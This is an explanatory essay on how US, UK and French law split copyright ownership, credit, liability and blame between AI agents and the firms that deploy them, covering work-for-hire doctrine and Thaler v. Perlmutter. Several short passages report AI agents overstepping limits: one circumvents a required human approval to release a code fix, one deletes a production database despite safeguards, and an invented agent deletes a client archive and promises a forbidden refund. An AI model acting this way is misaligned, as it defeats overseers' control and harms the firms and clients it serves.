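# Dividing credit and responsibility between an AI agent and the firm that deploys it

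## What an AI agent is, and the two questions its work raises

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by planning and taking actions with software tools, while people review few of its individual steps. Firms use agents for work they also hire people to do, such as writing code, answering customers, buying stock and keeping records. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) cites figures from the accounting firm KPMG that put deployment among organisations at about 11% in the first quarter of 2025 and 42% in the third. Agents' work raises two questions. The first is who owns what the agent makes and whose name goes on it. The second is who has to pay for any harm the agent does and who deserves the blame.

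For human workers, the law settles both questions by separating the doer, who makes the work or performs the act, from the sponsor, the person or firm for whose purposes the doer acts. In the United States, an employer can be the legal author of a text that an employee wrote. An employer also usually has to compensate people whom its employees injure while doing their jobs, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Judges and legislators made these rules when every doer was a human being. Whether the rules can work when the doer is software depends partly on what the software is and partly on which people and firms are involved with it.

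### From chatbot to agent

An AI agent takes a goal and carries out the steps itself, whereas a chatbot answers a question with text and a person decides what to do with it. In Raji and Bashir's travel example, a generative system can draft an itinerary, while an agent can also make the bookings and check that they do not clash with the traveller's other plans.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) describes an AI agent as a language model, the same kind of system that drives a chatbot, to which developers add resources for planning, memory and tool use. To plan, the model breaks a large task into smaller ones, often by writing out its reasoning step by step. For memory, the agent stores information outside the model and retrieves it when a step requires it. To use tools, it calls other programs through their interfaces, so it can search the web, read a company's private records or enter a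 user's credentials to complete a payment. Tool use raises the stakes because, as Kolt points out, an agent can run a phishing campaign rather than just explain how to run one, as a chatbot can.

Beyond this, there is no agreed definition of an AI agent. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement back to the 1970s and note that leading companies still differ. OpenAI's definition emphasizes a system finishing tasks independently on someone's behalf, while Anthropic's emphasizes a language model directing its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent instead define agents by degree, grading systems on five dimensions: how far they interact with their surroundings, learn, work without outside guidance, pursue objectives, and stay consistent over time.

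Lawyers need a narrower definition. In 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened more than twenty members of the country's legal community, and IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) describes the features they identified as relevant to liability. Autonomy is the degree to which a system runs without human intervention between the instruction and the outcome. Planning and decision-making covers breaking a task into parts, choosing between courses of action and changing course after a failure. Action-taking is the ability to change something in the world, for instance by updating a database, whereas a generative system only produces an output for a person to act on. Each feature removes a decision that a person would otherwise have made, and lawyers look to such decisions for somebody's choice or carelessness. The group noted that the amount of autonomy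 can still be a human design decision, such as the decision to give an agent a web browser.

Human review can be weaker in practice than the rules require. IMDA's group heard about an agent that had fixed a bug in a company's code and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix. One anecdote proves little about how often this happens. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), a position paper that draws on decades of research into automation, argues that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight, and that the way companies now build and deploy agents can wear down the overseer's ability to do the job.

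### Who stands around an agent

IMDA lists seven kinds of party, from the company that trains the model to strangers affected by the agent's actions. Four roles matter most. The developer trains the model or builds the agent product. Often these are separate companies, with other firms supplying tools and platforms in between. The deploying firm uses the agent in its own business. The individual user gives it a task. Outsiders are the people beyond those companies whom the agent's actions affect.

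The roles overlap. A model company may also sell a finished agent to the public. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines a user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI, so one agent can be another agent's user.

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, similarly distinguishes between companies that provide general-purpose models, companies that provide AI systems, and deployers, who use a system under their own authority. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points to a weakness in any such scheme. The model company knows most about the model, while the deploying firm knows most about where the agent will work. Some risks appear only when a particular model, set of tools and workplace are combined, and no one company sees the whole combination in advance.

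Ordinary employment has no close parallel to the developer, which *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes as "a third person in the room". A new travel agency clerk has had teachers, but an AI agent's developer leaves instructions that keep operating while the agent works. When a user asks for a holiday booking, for example, a system prompt (standing text that works in the background) screens the request for illegality. The developer also determines in advance what the agent can do.

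The 2025 AI Agent Index examined thirty AI agents and found that most ran on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. For 25 of the thirty, the companies disclosed no results from internal safety tests. The Index concluded that no single party in the chain, from model provider to agent builder to deployer, bears clear responsibility.

### Why an AI agent cannot own, owe or pay

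A legal person is a human being or an organisation that can own property, owe duties and be a party to a lawsuit. Lawyers call humans natural persons and organisations such as companies juristic persons. A company has no body or mind, but it can hold a bank account, sign a lease and lose in court because legislatures gave it those capacities. Legal personhood is granted by law, and intelligence is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

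AI agents do not have it, and IMDA's group agreed on that for Singapore. For the United States, Kolt describes an apparent consensus that an AI agent cannot be an agent under agency law, which governs when one party's actions on behalf of another affect the other's rights and duties. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006, classes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Its drafters qualified this with the words "at present", and Kolt lists scholars on both sides.

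Several American states have passed laws denying AI legal personhood. Idaho was the first, in July 2022, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, a law review article on AI and embryos. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. By June 2026, legislators in at least nine states had introduced or enacted such laws, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), a Regulatory Review essay that criticises them as premature and too categorical.

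Fear of a liability gap partly motivates state bills that would limit the legal status of AI. An Ohio bill would bar AI systems from owning property or holding a decision-making role in a company. Its champion, the legislator Thaddeus Claggett, told News From The States that courts must be able to name the human who did wrong, rather than a machine that somebody hid behind. James (2026), in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, reported that a similar proposal in Kentucky would prevent people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability.

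Because a firm's AI agent is not a legal person, it cannot hold the copyright in what it writes or owe a customer money. A court that ordered it to pay would find no account to collect from. People and companies remain accountable for what they do through AI, as IMDA's group stressed.

Legislators could still create AI persons, as some writers propose, but it is doubtful that this would help victims. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) carries the abstract of a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, who treats AI personhood as a separate pot of assets for the AI entity combined with limited liability for its owners. Victims could then claim only against the pot. New entities would cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could spread its activity across many of them and leave each one nearly empty. Many would also run on the same model, so a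 single defect could cause harm through all of them at once, and the usual method of pooling separate risks would fail. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) oppose AI personhood on wider grounds, arguing that human-like rights rest on consciousness, that present systems are unlikely to have it, and that granting them personhood would be disastrous.

### Ownership, credit, liability and blame

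Both questions about an agent's work are ambiguous in everyday speech because each relies on a word with two meanings. "Author" can mean the one who owns a text or the one who wrote it, and "responsible" can mean the one who must pay or the one who is at fault. These four meanings need to be kept separate.

Ownership of a result is the legal power to use it, sell it and stop others from copying it. Being named as its maker means having one's name on the cover, in the byline or in the credit line. Legal liability for harm is a duty to compensate that a court can enforce. Moral blame is the judgment that someone acted badly and deserves reproach.

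With human workers, ownership, credit, liability and blame are easy to separate. A magazine can own a photograph while the credit line carries the staff photographer's name. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the delivery company will probably pay, and the cyclist will probably be angry with the driver. If it then emerges that managers had set a schedule nobody could meet without speeding, much of the blame moves to them, but the cyclist's hospital bill stays the same.

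An AI agent complicates ownership, liability, credit and blame in different ways. Only a legal person can own something or be liable, so the agent can do neither. Credit doesn't require a legal person, since a publisher can print any name on a cover. Blame is harder, because people get angry at machines, but whether a machine can deserve blame is a question about moral agency, which Kolt deliberately leaves to philosophers. Liability also has purposes besides assigning blame. IMDA's group named compensating victims and deterring harmful conduct alongside accountability, and a party with no money can't compensate anyone or be deterred by a damages award.

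When an employee does the work, the firm usually owns it and pays most of the damages if something goes wrong, while the employee keeps the credit and often the blame. The employee is also a legal person, whom a victim can sue and who can sign a contract about rights. When an AI agent does the work, only the firm is a legal person. That might make matters simpler, since no employee can compete with the firm for the copyright or share the damages. It might also mean that the existing rules don't work, because a rule that gives an employer an author's rights or a wrongdoer's liability seems to need an author or a wrongdoer to start from. Much of the legal argument about AI agents is about which of these views is right.

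### An invented example: the travel company

In an invented case, a travel company runs an AI agent bought from a software vendor, which built it on a language model that another company trained. The agent writes for the travel company's website, answers customers and manages its files, and staff look at the results only now and then.

A marketing employee asks the agent for a city guide. The agent writes the text and makes the illustrations, and the company publishes the guide unchanged.

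The same week, a customer asks the company's chat service for money back on a trip, and the agent promises a $600 refund that company policy forbids.

Later an employee tells the agent to tidy the company's storage. While doing so, the agent deletes a client's booking archive, causing a $100,000 loss.

The vendor and the model company are developers, and the travel company is the deploying firm. The employees who set the tasks are users. Under the definition in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the customer who opened the chat is also a user, although the customer is outside the firm. The client whose archive disappeared never dealt with the agent.

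The company got the guide it asked for, and the question is who owns it and who gets the credit. With the refund and the archive, the agent did not do what the company wanted, and the question is who pays and who is to blame. The candidates are the travel company, the vendor, the model company and the employees who gave the instructions.

Both mishaps have real counterparts. Gardhouse and colleagues recount an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude ran a small vending business in the company's office. It found suppliers and spotted what staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version with better oversight tools did well in the same office, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. The nearest match for the archive is a case from April 2026, cited by IMDA,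 in which a coding agent deleted a company's production database despite safeguards.

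## Work made for hire: how the employer becomes the legal author

If a copywriter on the travel company's staff had written the city guide, the company would own the copyright under American law from the moment the copywriter typed the words, even if nobody had ever mentioned copyright. Under a rule called work made for hire, the company would be the guide's legal author, so the copywriter would have no copyright to transfer.

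### The default rule and the exception

Section 201(a) of Title 17 of the US Code, the federal copyright statute, gives initial ownership of a copyright to the work's author, normally the person who put an idea into a fixed form, such as a manuscript or a carving. A company that wants to own the copyright needs a written transfer signed by that person.

For a work made for hire, section 201(b) provides that the employer, or whoever else had the work prepared, "is considered the author for purposes of this title" and owns all the rights in the copyright unless both sides have signed an agreement to the contrary. Congress made the employer the author rather than presuming a transfer from the employee, so the employee never holds the copyright, and every other rule that depends on who the author is changes as well.

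Section 101 sets out two ways for a work to qualify as made for hire. One covers whatever an employee prepares within the scope of employment, which means acts close enough to the job. That includes a guide the copywriter writes for the company's website, but almost certainly not a novel the copywriter writes at weekends.

The commission route covers only some of the work that a firm orders from an outsider. Both sides must sign a document that expressly calls the piece a work made for hire, and the piece must fall into one of nine categories: a contribution to a collective work such as a magazine, part of a film or other audiovisual work, a translation, a supplementary work such as a foreword, a compilation, an instructional text, a test, answer material for a test, or an atlas. Novels and sculptures are not on the list. The House of Representatives report on the 1976 statute describes the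 list as a compromise reached after extensive revision.

### Who counts as an employee

The statute does not define "employee", and by the late 1980s the federal appeals courts disagreed about its meaning. The US Supreme Court took up the question in *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid* (1989). The Community for Creative Non-Violence (CCNV), a Washington association that worked to end homelessness, wanted a sculpture for a Christmas pageant in 1985. Its members came up with a modern Nativity scene, with a homeless family huddled on a steam grate, and chose the title and inscription. James Earl Reid, a Baltimore sculptor, agreed to make the figures for no more than $15,000 and donated his own labour.

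CCNV's members visited Reid while he worked. One of them pointed out that homeless people tended to lie down on the grates to keep warm, and from then on Reid sketched only reclining figures. The members also insisted on a shopping cart for the family's belongings, where Reid had proposed suitcases or shopping bags. Reid and CCNV never signed a contract. After the pageant they quarreled over plans to take the statue on tour, and each filed a copyright registration.

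The trial judge gave the copyright to CCNV because it had been the motivating force behind the statue. At the time, "employee" could be read to mean anyone whose product the hiring party had the right to control, anyone whose work the hiring party had in fact controlled, anyone who was an employee under agency law, or only people on a formal salary. The Supreme Court adopted the agency-law definition.

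One reason was the statute's use of "scope of employment," a term from agency law. When Congress uses a term with a settled common-law meaning and doesn't define it, judges presume that Congress meant that meaning. The structure of section 101 gave a stronger reason. Anyone who commissions a work can specify what they want, so if a right to control the product made the maker an employee, many commissioned works would qualify by the employee route, and the nine categories and the signed agreement would have little effect.

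The actual control test also left ownership uncertain until late in the job, when it became clear how closely the client had supervised. A client that had neglected to obtain the rights by contract could claim authorship years later by pointing to its supervision. Congress had wanted the parties to know in advance who would own what, so that they could set a price.

Under the agency-law test, a court asks whether the hiring party has the right to control the manner and means by which the maker gets the work done. It also considers:

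- the skill the work takes, who supplies the tools and where the work happens
- how long the relationship lasts, and whether the hiring party can assign further projects
- how far the maker decides when and how long to work, and who hires and pays any assistants
- the method of payment, the employee benefits and the tax treatment
- whether the work is part of the hiring party's regular business, and whether the hiring party is in business at all

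No single factor is decisive. The Court accepted that CCNV had directed Reid closely enough to get the sculpture it wanted. But Reid was a skilled sculptor with his own tools and his own studio in another city. He worked for CCNV for less than two months, set his own hours, hired his own assistants and received a sum for the finished job. CCNV paid no payroll taxes or benefits and had no right to assign him another project. Reid was therefore an independent contractor, someone hired for a result who chooses how to reach it. Since sculpture is not one of the nine categories and there was no signed agreement, CCNV could not be the author under this rule. The Court left open whether CCNV and Reid might be joint authors.

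Under the rule, authorship depends on the working relationship between the client and the hired party, so a client does not become the author by conceiving a work and giving detailed instructions for it.

### A screenwriter and his typewriter

The factors can conflict, as they did in *Horror Inc. v. Miller* (2021), a ruling by the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit on the screenplay of the 1980 film *Friday the 13th*. Midpage's case summary gives the background. In 1979 Victor Miller, a professional screenwriter, agreed to write the script for a production company called Manny. He signed a two-page contract for two lump sums totalling $9,282. He worked at home on his own typewriter but collaborated closely with the producer, Sean Cunningham.

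Cunningham's input was evidence of control, but it favoured treating Miller as an employee only marginally, according to IPWatchdog's *Second Circuit Copyright Ruling Affirms Independent Contractor Status* (2021). The rest of the evidence favoured Miller. Screenwriting is skilled work, he supplied his own equipment, and Manny paid a flat price for one script. Miller also belonged to the Writers Guild, a union whose collective agreement Manny had signed, but the judges held that his membership mattered only as far as it bore on the other factors, such as whether he received the usual employee benefits. They ruled that he had been an independent contractor.

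A screenplay is part of a motion picture, which is one of the nine categories. A signed clause in 1979 expressly calling the script a work made for hire would probably have made the company its author and prevented the lawsuit.

The travel company's copywriter is a much easier case. The company pays a salary, withholds tax and supplies the laptop. Publishing guides is part of its regular business, and a manager can assign the copywriter another city to cover.

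### What the maker loses

Miller fought over his status because independent contractors can recover rights they have signed away. Section 203, reproduced in the US Copyright Office's *Copyright Ownership and Transfer*, lets an author cancel a transfer during a five-year window that generally opens 35 years after the grant. The author must give two to ten years' notice and cannot waive the right by contract. Miller served his notices in 2016. Films and other adaptations made before the cancellation can stay in use on the old terms, and foreign rights do not come back. Section 203 excludes works made for hire, so a staff writer in Miller's place could not have reclaimed any rights.

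Work-for-hire status also changes how long the copyright lasts. For most works, the term is the author's life plus 70 years. The House report printed in the US Code notes that this formula fails when the "author" is not an individual. Congress therefore gave works made for hire a fixed term, which Lagessie (2026), in *Machine-Crafted Masterpieces*, quotes as 95 years from first publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. The fixed term can be shorter than the usual one. A guide that staff write and publish in 2026 would stay in copyright until the end of 2121, but if the copywriter owned it and died in 2060, the copyright would last until the end of 2130.

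Employees also lose moral rights, an author's personal rights to be named and to object when someone mutilates the work. In the United States, the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 grants these rights for a narrow range of works, including paintings, sculptures and small signed editions, but excludes works made for hire.

*Carter v. Helmsley-Spear*, a 1995 appeals court case, shows how much the exclusion can matter. Three sculptors filled the lobby of a building in Queens, New York, with a walk-through installation. They had full artistic freedom, but they also received weekly pay and benefits, and their boss could give them other tasks. The court held that they were employees, so they could not use the 1990 Act to stop the building's owner from removing the work.

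### Why make the employer the author?

One justification is that the employer invests in the work and carries the risk of failure, because it pays wages whether or not the work sells. The Supreme Court similarly observed that the nine categories of commissioned work are usually prepared at the instance, direction and risk of a publisher or producer.

Another reason is that somebody has to be able to sell the finished product. Film is the standard example. Everyone who contributes authorship to a film would normally be a joint author, and each joint author can license the whole work to anyone, subject to sharing the profits with the others. According to the House report, the question of co-ownership does not come up because film workers are usually employees for hire. This lets a distributor deal with one company.

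Both are good reasons for the employer to own the copyright, but weaker reasons to call the employer the author, because an automatic transfer from the employee would also leave a single owner. Authorship mainly makes the employer's ownership more secure, since the employee has no transfer to cancel.

While Congress was drafting the 1976 statute, screenwriters and film composers asked for a less one-sided rule, similar to the shop right doctrine in patent law. The employer could use a work as far as its regular business required, and the employee would keep all other rights as long as he or she did not authorise competing uses. The House committee rejected the proposal because it thought the gain for individual writers was "highly conjectural" and did not want to exchange a well-established rule for uncertainty.

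The dispute continues. *Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Double Bind*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, stresses that creators often do not own their work, and that corporate owners have more influence over the law. Its example is the New York Times lawsuit over the use of the newspaper's articles to train AI models. A win could greatly increase the newspaper's income from those articles without changing its writers' contracts.

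Critics also object that the rule leaves the maker out of the legal record. The copyright registration for the film *Friday the 13th* names a company, Georgetown, as the author, and Georgetown had acquired its rights from Manny. A Copyright Office study cited by the Supreme Court put works for hire at about 40% of all registrations as of 1955. The rule lets an employer credit the people who did the work but gives them no claim to credit.

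### Britain and France keep the maker in view

British law gives the employer the copyright but still treats the employee as the author. Under section 9 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, the author is the person who creates the work. Under section 11, when an employee makes a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work in the course of employment, the employer is its "first owner" unless the two have agreed otherwise. A freelancer usually keeps the copyright in a commissioned work, and Britain has no counterpart to the nine American categories. Copyright usually lasts for the human creator's life plus 70 years, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *A quick guide to protecting your creative work* (2026).

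In a dispute between a programmer named Penhallurick and his employer, the software company MD5, the judge treated Penhallurick as the author of all the software at issue, according to SCL's *Employee fails to assert copyright in software despite developing in own time*. But MD5 was the first owner of whatever he had made in the course of his employment. Penhallurick argued that this did not include software he had written mostly at home on his own equipment. Freshfields' *Whose copyright is it anyway* reports that the Court of Appeal upheld the ruling against him.

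In Britain, authors have a right to be identified, but section 79 of the 1988 Act removes it for anything done with the copyright owner's authority if the author's employer was the first owner. So an employee in Penhallurick's position is legally the author but cannot insist on a byline.

Section 9(3) of the 1988 Act also covers works that a computer generates without a human author. The author is the person who made the arrangements needed to create the work, so the machine does not need to be anyone's employee. Protection lasts 50 years from creation, and nobody has a right to be named as the author of such a work. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) concludes that when someone uses a general-purpose AI system, the author will usually be whoever typed the prompt. In the travel company's case, that points to the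 marketing employee.

The same report identifies a contradiction in section 9(3). The section applies only to original works, and British courts now define an original work as its author's own intellectual creation, bearing the author's personal touch. It is hard to see how a work with no human author could meet that test. The department thought a court was unlikely to rule that the section could never apply, but there is almost no case law. The department found minimal evidence that anyone relies on the protection, and 78% of those who answered the online survey questions opposed keeping it. In March 2026 the government proposed to remove it while continuing to monitor its use.

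Section 9(3) was still in force in autumn 2026. In the House of Commons letter *AI and copyright* (2026), dated 13 October, Caroline Dinenage, chair of the culture and media committee, complained that the government had yet to say what regulatory action it would take on AI and copyright.

Creative employees keep more rights in France than in the United States. Under article L111-1 of the French Intellectual Property Code, signing an employment contract does not deprive an author of the copyright. The employee is the first owner, and the employer needs a written assignment that specifies which rights it covers. An assignment of everything the employee will ever create is void. Moral rights last forever, and an author cannot sell them. French law comes closer to the American result in some cases. The employer gets the economic rights in software that employees write, and the copyright in a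 collective work, such as a dictionary, belongs to whoever directs and publishes it.

The French and American rules conflicted over John Huston's film *The Asphalt Jungle*. Huston had made it for an American studio, which was the film's author under American law. When a French television channel planned to show a colourised version, his heirs objected. In 1991 France's highest civil court held that Huston was an author for moral rights purposes because he had created the film, regardless of his American contract.

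### Ownership without liability

Section 201(b) makes the employer the author for the purposes of the copyright statute and gives it the rights in the copyright. It does not cover who pays when a work, or the person making it, causes harm.

Suppose the copywriter's guide sends walkers along a collapsed cliff path and one of them is hurt, or the copywriter uses a stranger's photograph without permission. The company might have to pay in either case, but not because it is the guide's legal author. The walker would have to rely on negligence law, and the photographer on infringement law and the separate rule that makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs. In *Generating Rembrandt*, Yanisky-Ravid (2017) proposed treating AI systems as the hired creators of their users' works, and she had to add responsibility for damage as a further element of the model.

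The same firm often ends up with both ownership and liability, which makes the two easy to confuse. The Supreme Court took its test for "employee" from agency law, which also helps decide when an employer is liable for an employee's wrongs, so a firm that is the author of its copywriter's guide is usually also liable for the copywriter's carelessness at work. The company and the copywriter can sign an agreement that gives the copywriter the copyright, but no agreement between them can cancel the injured walker's claim.

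## Whether an AI agent can count as the hired creator

The travel company's AI agent wrote a city guide that the company might have asked its copywriter to write. If American law treated the agent as an employee, like the copywriter, the company would be the guide's legal author. Several legal scholars have proposed something like this, but American courts have so far refused because they read the rule on employees' work as requiring a human creator.

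### The user as the machine's employer

Yanisky-Ravid starts from the claim that AI systems like e-David and The Next Rembrandt are the actual creators of what they produce. e-David is a painting robot at the University of Konstanz whose software uses a camera to choose colours and brushstrokes as the picture develops. In The Next Rembrandt, a 2016 project, experts in engineering, history and art taught a program Rembrandt's style so that it could produce a new portrait. She considers the programmers' achievement impressive, but they had no creative input into the particular picture, so she sees little reason to make them its authors.

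If the system is the creator, it needs an employer. Yanisky-Ravid usually gives that role to the user, who tells the machine what to paint or write about. The employer may also be whoever takes the financial risk of buying or hiring the machine and supplying it with materials. Both descriptions fit the travel company, because its employee instructed the agent on its behalf and the company pays for the agent.

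Her next premise is that whoever benefits from the system's work should bear responsibility for it. She follows Jack Balkin, a Yale law professor, who argues that laws about robots should bind the people and organisations that use them. Users have a reason to distribute output they own, and to run the system carefully if they have to pay for infringements and damage. Yanisky-Ravid therefore gives the user both the copyright and the accountability.

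Her model would also settle who owns a work with many contributors. Teams spent several years on The Next Rembrandt, and working out each member's share of its paintings would be extremely difficult. Under her model, ING, the bank behind the project, would hold the whole copyright.

Comparing an AI agent to an employee is in some tension with Balkin's warning against imagining a little person with good or bad intentions inside the machine. Yanisky-Ravid sees her model's recognition of AI's human-like features as an advantage. But if calling the AI an employee only serves to assign rights and duties to the user, a statute could name the user directly, much as British law names the person who made the arrangements for a computer-generated work.

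### The difficulties she concedes

Yanisky-Ravid lists several problems with her own proposal. The most serious is that it assumes the machine's output can be copyrighted. If the output gets no protection, it is doubtful that the machine's employer could acquire any. She concludes that the proposal needs new legislation, including a rule that works can have copyright even if no human created them.

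The existing work-for-hire rule also fits software badly. A system might produce something outside its "job", and a job is hard to define for a machine that can do almost anything on request. Yanisky-Ravid compares a system acting autonomously to an independent contractor, so its output would have to fall within the nine categories of commissioned work. Both sides would also have to sign an agreement, which an AI agent cannot do.

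The test for employees is no easier to apply. As with the copywriter, the travel company can assign the agent new guides as part of its regular business, which points to employment. But the agent receives no salary or benefits and pays no tax. Judges use these factors to tell whether a person depends on an employer or runs their own business, and an AI agent does neither.

Yanisky-Ravid also accepts that owners of creative machines may invest too little to justify a new legal framework. Work made for hire partly rewards the investment of a firm such as a record company, which has to find musicians, pay for a studio and sound engineers, and wait months for a finished song. The owner of a creative machine buys it, supplies the materials and lets it run without paying it. Yanisky-Ravid asks, without answering, what would happen in France, where creative employees keep their rights, and what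 would happen when copyright does not cover a system's products or actions.

### Should the developer own the work instead?

Law professor Annemarie Bridy had already suggested applying the work-made-for-hire doctrine to AI output in her 2012 article *Coding Creativity*. Israel Desks' *The US-Israel Legal Review 2026* summarises her idea as treating the AI as an employee and the user or developer as the employer. This gives the output an owner without giving the machine any rights. In that summary, the idea settles only ownership, whereas Yanisky-Ravid also wants it to settle who pays for harm.

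Jung (2020), in *Do Androids Dream of Copyright?*, chose the developer as the legal author. Her proposal combines work made for hire with the British rule on computer-generated works. The AI would be the "author-in-fact" and the programmer the "author-in-law", with special provisions on copyright duration. Jung thought earlier proposals had neglected liability and a fair return on investment, and she wanted the label to show clearly who carried the risks as well as the benefits.

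The programmer is a natural choice for the systems Jung had in mind. Researchers trained one of them, Deep-speare, on about 2,600 sonnets so that it would write more, so they had decided what kind of work it would produce. The company that trains a general language model doesn't decide that it will produce a guide to a particular city. Under Jung's rule, the travel company's guide could belong to the agent's vendor or to the model company, and so could the guides of every competitor using the same agent. The parties could reverse this by contract, but it would be a strange default.

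Jung also describes how a business coped without a special rule. The app company Endel used an algorithm to generate sound for sleep and concentration, and its distributor, Warner Music, needed songwriters' names to register the tracks. Endel's staff had built the program but not composed the audio. The company listed all six employees as the songwriters of all 600 tracks.

### Does owning a work make anyone liable for it?

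Yanisky-Ravid's proposal depends on a link between ownership and accountability, which is its weakest point. She writes that under the existing work-made-for-hire rule, the employer is also responsible for the creator's infringements and for harm the work causes. The copyright statute contains no such rule. Her footnote cites two sections of the patent statute and an article by Catherine Fisk on the law of employees' inventions. She may have meant the copyright sections with the same numbers, but those only define terms and list the kinds of work copyright protects.

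Liability for negligence depends on whose carelessness caused the injury, not on who owns the copyright. Suppose the travel company sells the copyright in its guide to a publisher, and the next day a walker using an older printout is hurt on the collapsed cliff path. If liability followed ownership, the walker could sue the publisher, which had nothing to do with the directions, but not the travel company. Under the same rule, the walker could sue nobody if the guide had no copyright.

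Yanisky-Ravid anticipates the objection that tort and criminal law rest on different justifications from copyright. She replies that copyright law is a sensible place to begin because AI systems are themselves copyrighted software. This doesn't answer the objection, since the software in a car's brakes is also copyrighted, and copyright ownership doesn't decide who is liable for a crash.

Yanisky-Ravid's argument would be better if it treated ownership and liability as two consequences of the same facts. The deploying firm chose to use the agent, directed it and hoped to profit from it. Those facts may be good reasons for the firm both to own the output and to pay for harm, but each conclusion needs its own rule. She leaves some room for this, since she accepts that particular damage might be traceable to someone other than the user.

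Separate rules would also cover cases that copyright cannot. When the travel company's agent deletes a client's archive, it creates no work for anyone to own. The company also does not want to own the mistaken refund promise.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, argued in court that a machine could count as a hired creator. He had built an AI system called the Creativity Machine, which generated a picture that he titled *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. His 2019 copyright application named the Creativity Machine as the author and himself as the owner, and described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused to register it because no human being had created it. Thaler asked the Office to reconsider twice, and both times he agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship and disputed only whether that mattered.

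In his second request, Thaler also argued that he should own the picture as a work made for hire, since companies can already be authors without being human. The Office's Review Board answered that he had no contract with the machine. In 2023 a federal district judge rejected the argument for a more basic reason, because the rule applies only when there is a copyright to claim and this picture had never qualified for one.

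The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* on 18 March 2025. Judge Patricia Millett noted that the copyright statute does not define "author", and she looked at what the rest of the statute assumes about authors. Authors own property from the moment they create a work. The usual copyright term depends on when they die, and their widows, widowers and children can inherit the right to cancel a transfer. They have nationalities and signatures, and joint authors must intend to combine their contributions. When the statute mentions machines, it treats them as tools that people own, use and repair.

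Millett argued that the provisions, taken together, make sense only if authors are human. She did not claim that every author must have all these attributes. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote copyrighted books even though the law barred them from owning the copyright.

She also relied on history. The Copyright Office had formally required a human author since 1973. In 1978, a national commission that Congress had set up to study new technology concluded that a computer was an "inert instrument", like a camera or a typewriter, which did only what someone directed it to do. The court used this description as evidence of what Congress meant by "author" in 1976, and for that purpose it doesn't matter that it poorly describes an AI agent that plans its own steps.

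Thaler's best textual argument was section 201(b), under which a company that hires a creator is "considered the author". Millett replied that the word "considered" was crucial, because Congress could have written that the hirer *is* the author but did not. In her reading, copyright protection attaches to a human creator's work and passes instantly, by law, to whoever hired that person, so a work with no human creator has no protection to pass on.

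Her description of an instant transfer is questionable, because section 201(b) gives the copyright to the employer from the start, but the result doesn't depend on it. Copyright covers only "original works of authorship", and that limit also applies to works made for hire. If authorship means human authorship, a human must have made the work before it matters who employed them.

Thaler also argued that he himself was the author because he had built and used the machine. He first raised this argument in the district court, which held that he had given it up by insisting to the Copyright Office that the machine worked alone. He challenged that ruling in a single sentence on appeal, and the D.C. Circuit held that this was too little to preserve the argument. The court therefore never decided how much a person using AI must contribute to count as the author, which is the question most deploying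 firms care about.

On 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, which left the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning. The ruling formally binds only the federal courts in Washington, D.C., but other appeals courts have reached similar conclusions. Millett cited a Seventh Circuit decision that authors must be human and a Ninth Circuit decision that an animal cannot be an author.

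Yanisky-Ravid was among the law professors who filed a brief supporting Thaler. Congress could still adopt her proposal after he lost, since she had written in 2017 that it would need new legislation. Millett also left any change to Congress, and she remarked that machines do not respond to economic incentives, so refusing them authorship would not make them produce less. The Copyright Office had recommended against changing the law two months before the ruling.

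### How much a human has to contribute

The second part of the US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) deals with whether AI output can have copyright. According to *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026), a post on the law firm blog IP & Media Law Updates, the Office concluded that human authors keep the copyright when they use AI as an assisting tool, but that material AI generates entirely gets none. Officials have to judge cases in between on their facts.

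The Office concluded that prompts alone do not give someone authorship of the output, because prompts are instructions that convey ideas, and copyright protects only the expression of ideas. The same prompt can produce very different results, which the Office took as a sign that the person writing it lacks control over the expression. A person can still own any of their own expression that remains perceptible in the output, along with their creative changes to the output and their creative selection or arrangement of it.

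In *Allen v. Perlmutter*, a case before a federal court in Colorado, the artist Jason Allen is challenging how the Office applies these rules. Allen gave the image generator Midjourney more than 600 prompts, chose an image from the results, altered it in Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. He then applied to register the entire picture. The Office agreed that his alterations were creative, but it asked him to disclaim the underlying Midjourney image, and he refused.

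The US Copyright Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) argues that Allen supplied ideas and then picked a favourite, and that neither step made him the author of the image, however much work he put in. It adds that he could probably have registered the picture if he had accepted the disclaimer. The Office requires one whenever a work contains more than a trivial amount of material that the applicant did not create, including material by other people. By January 2026 it had registered thousands of works that people had created using AI.

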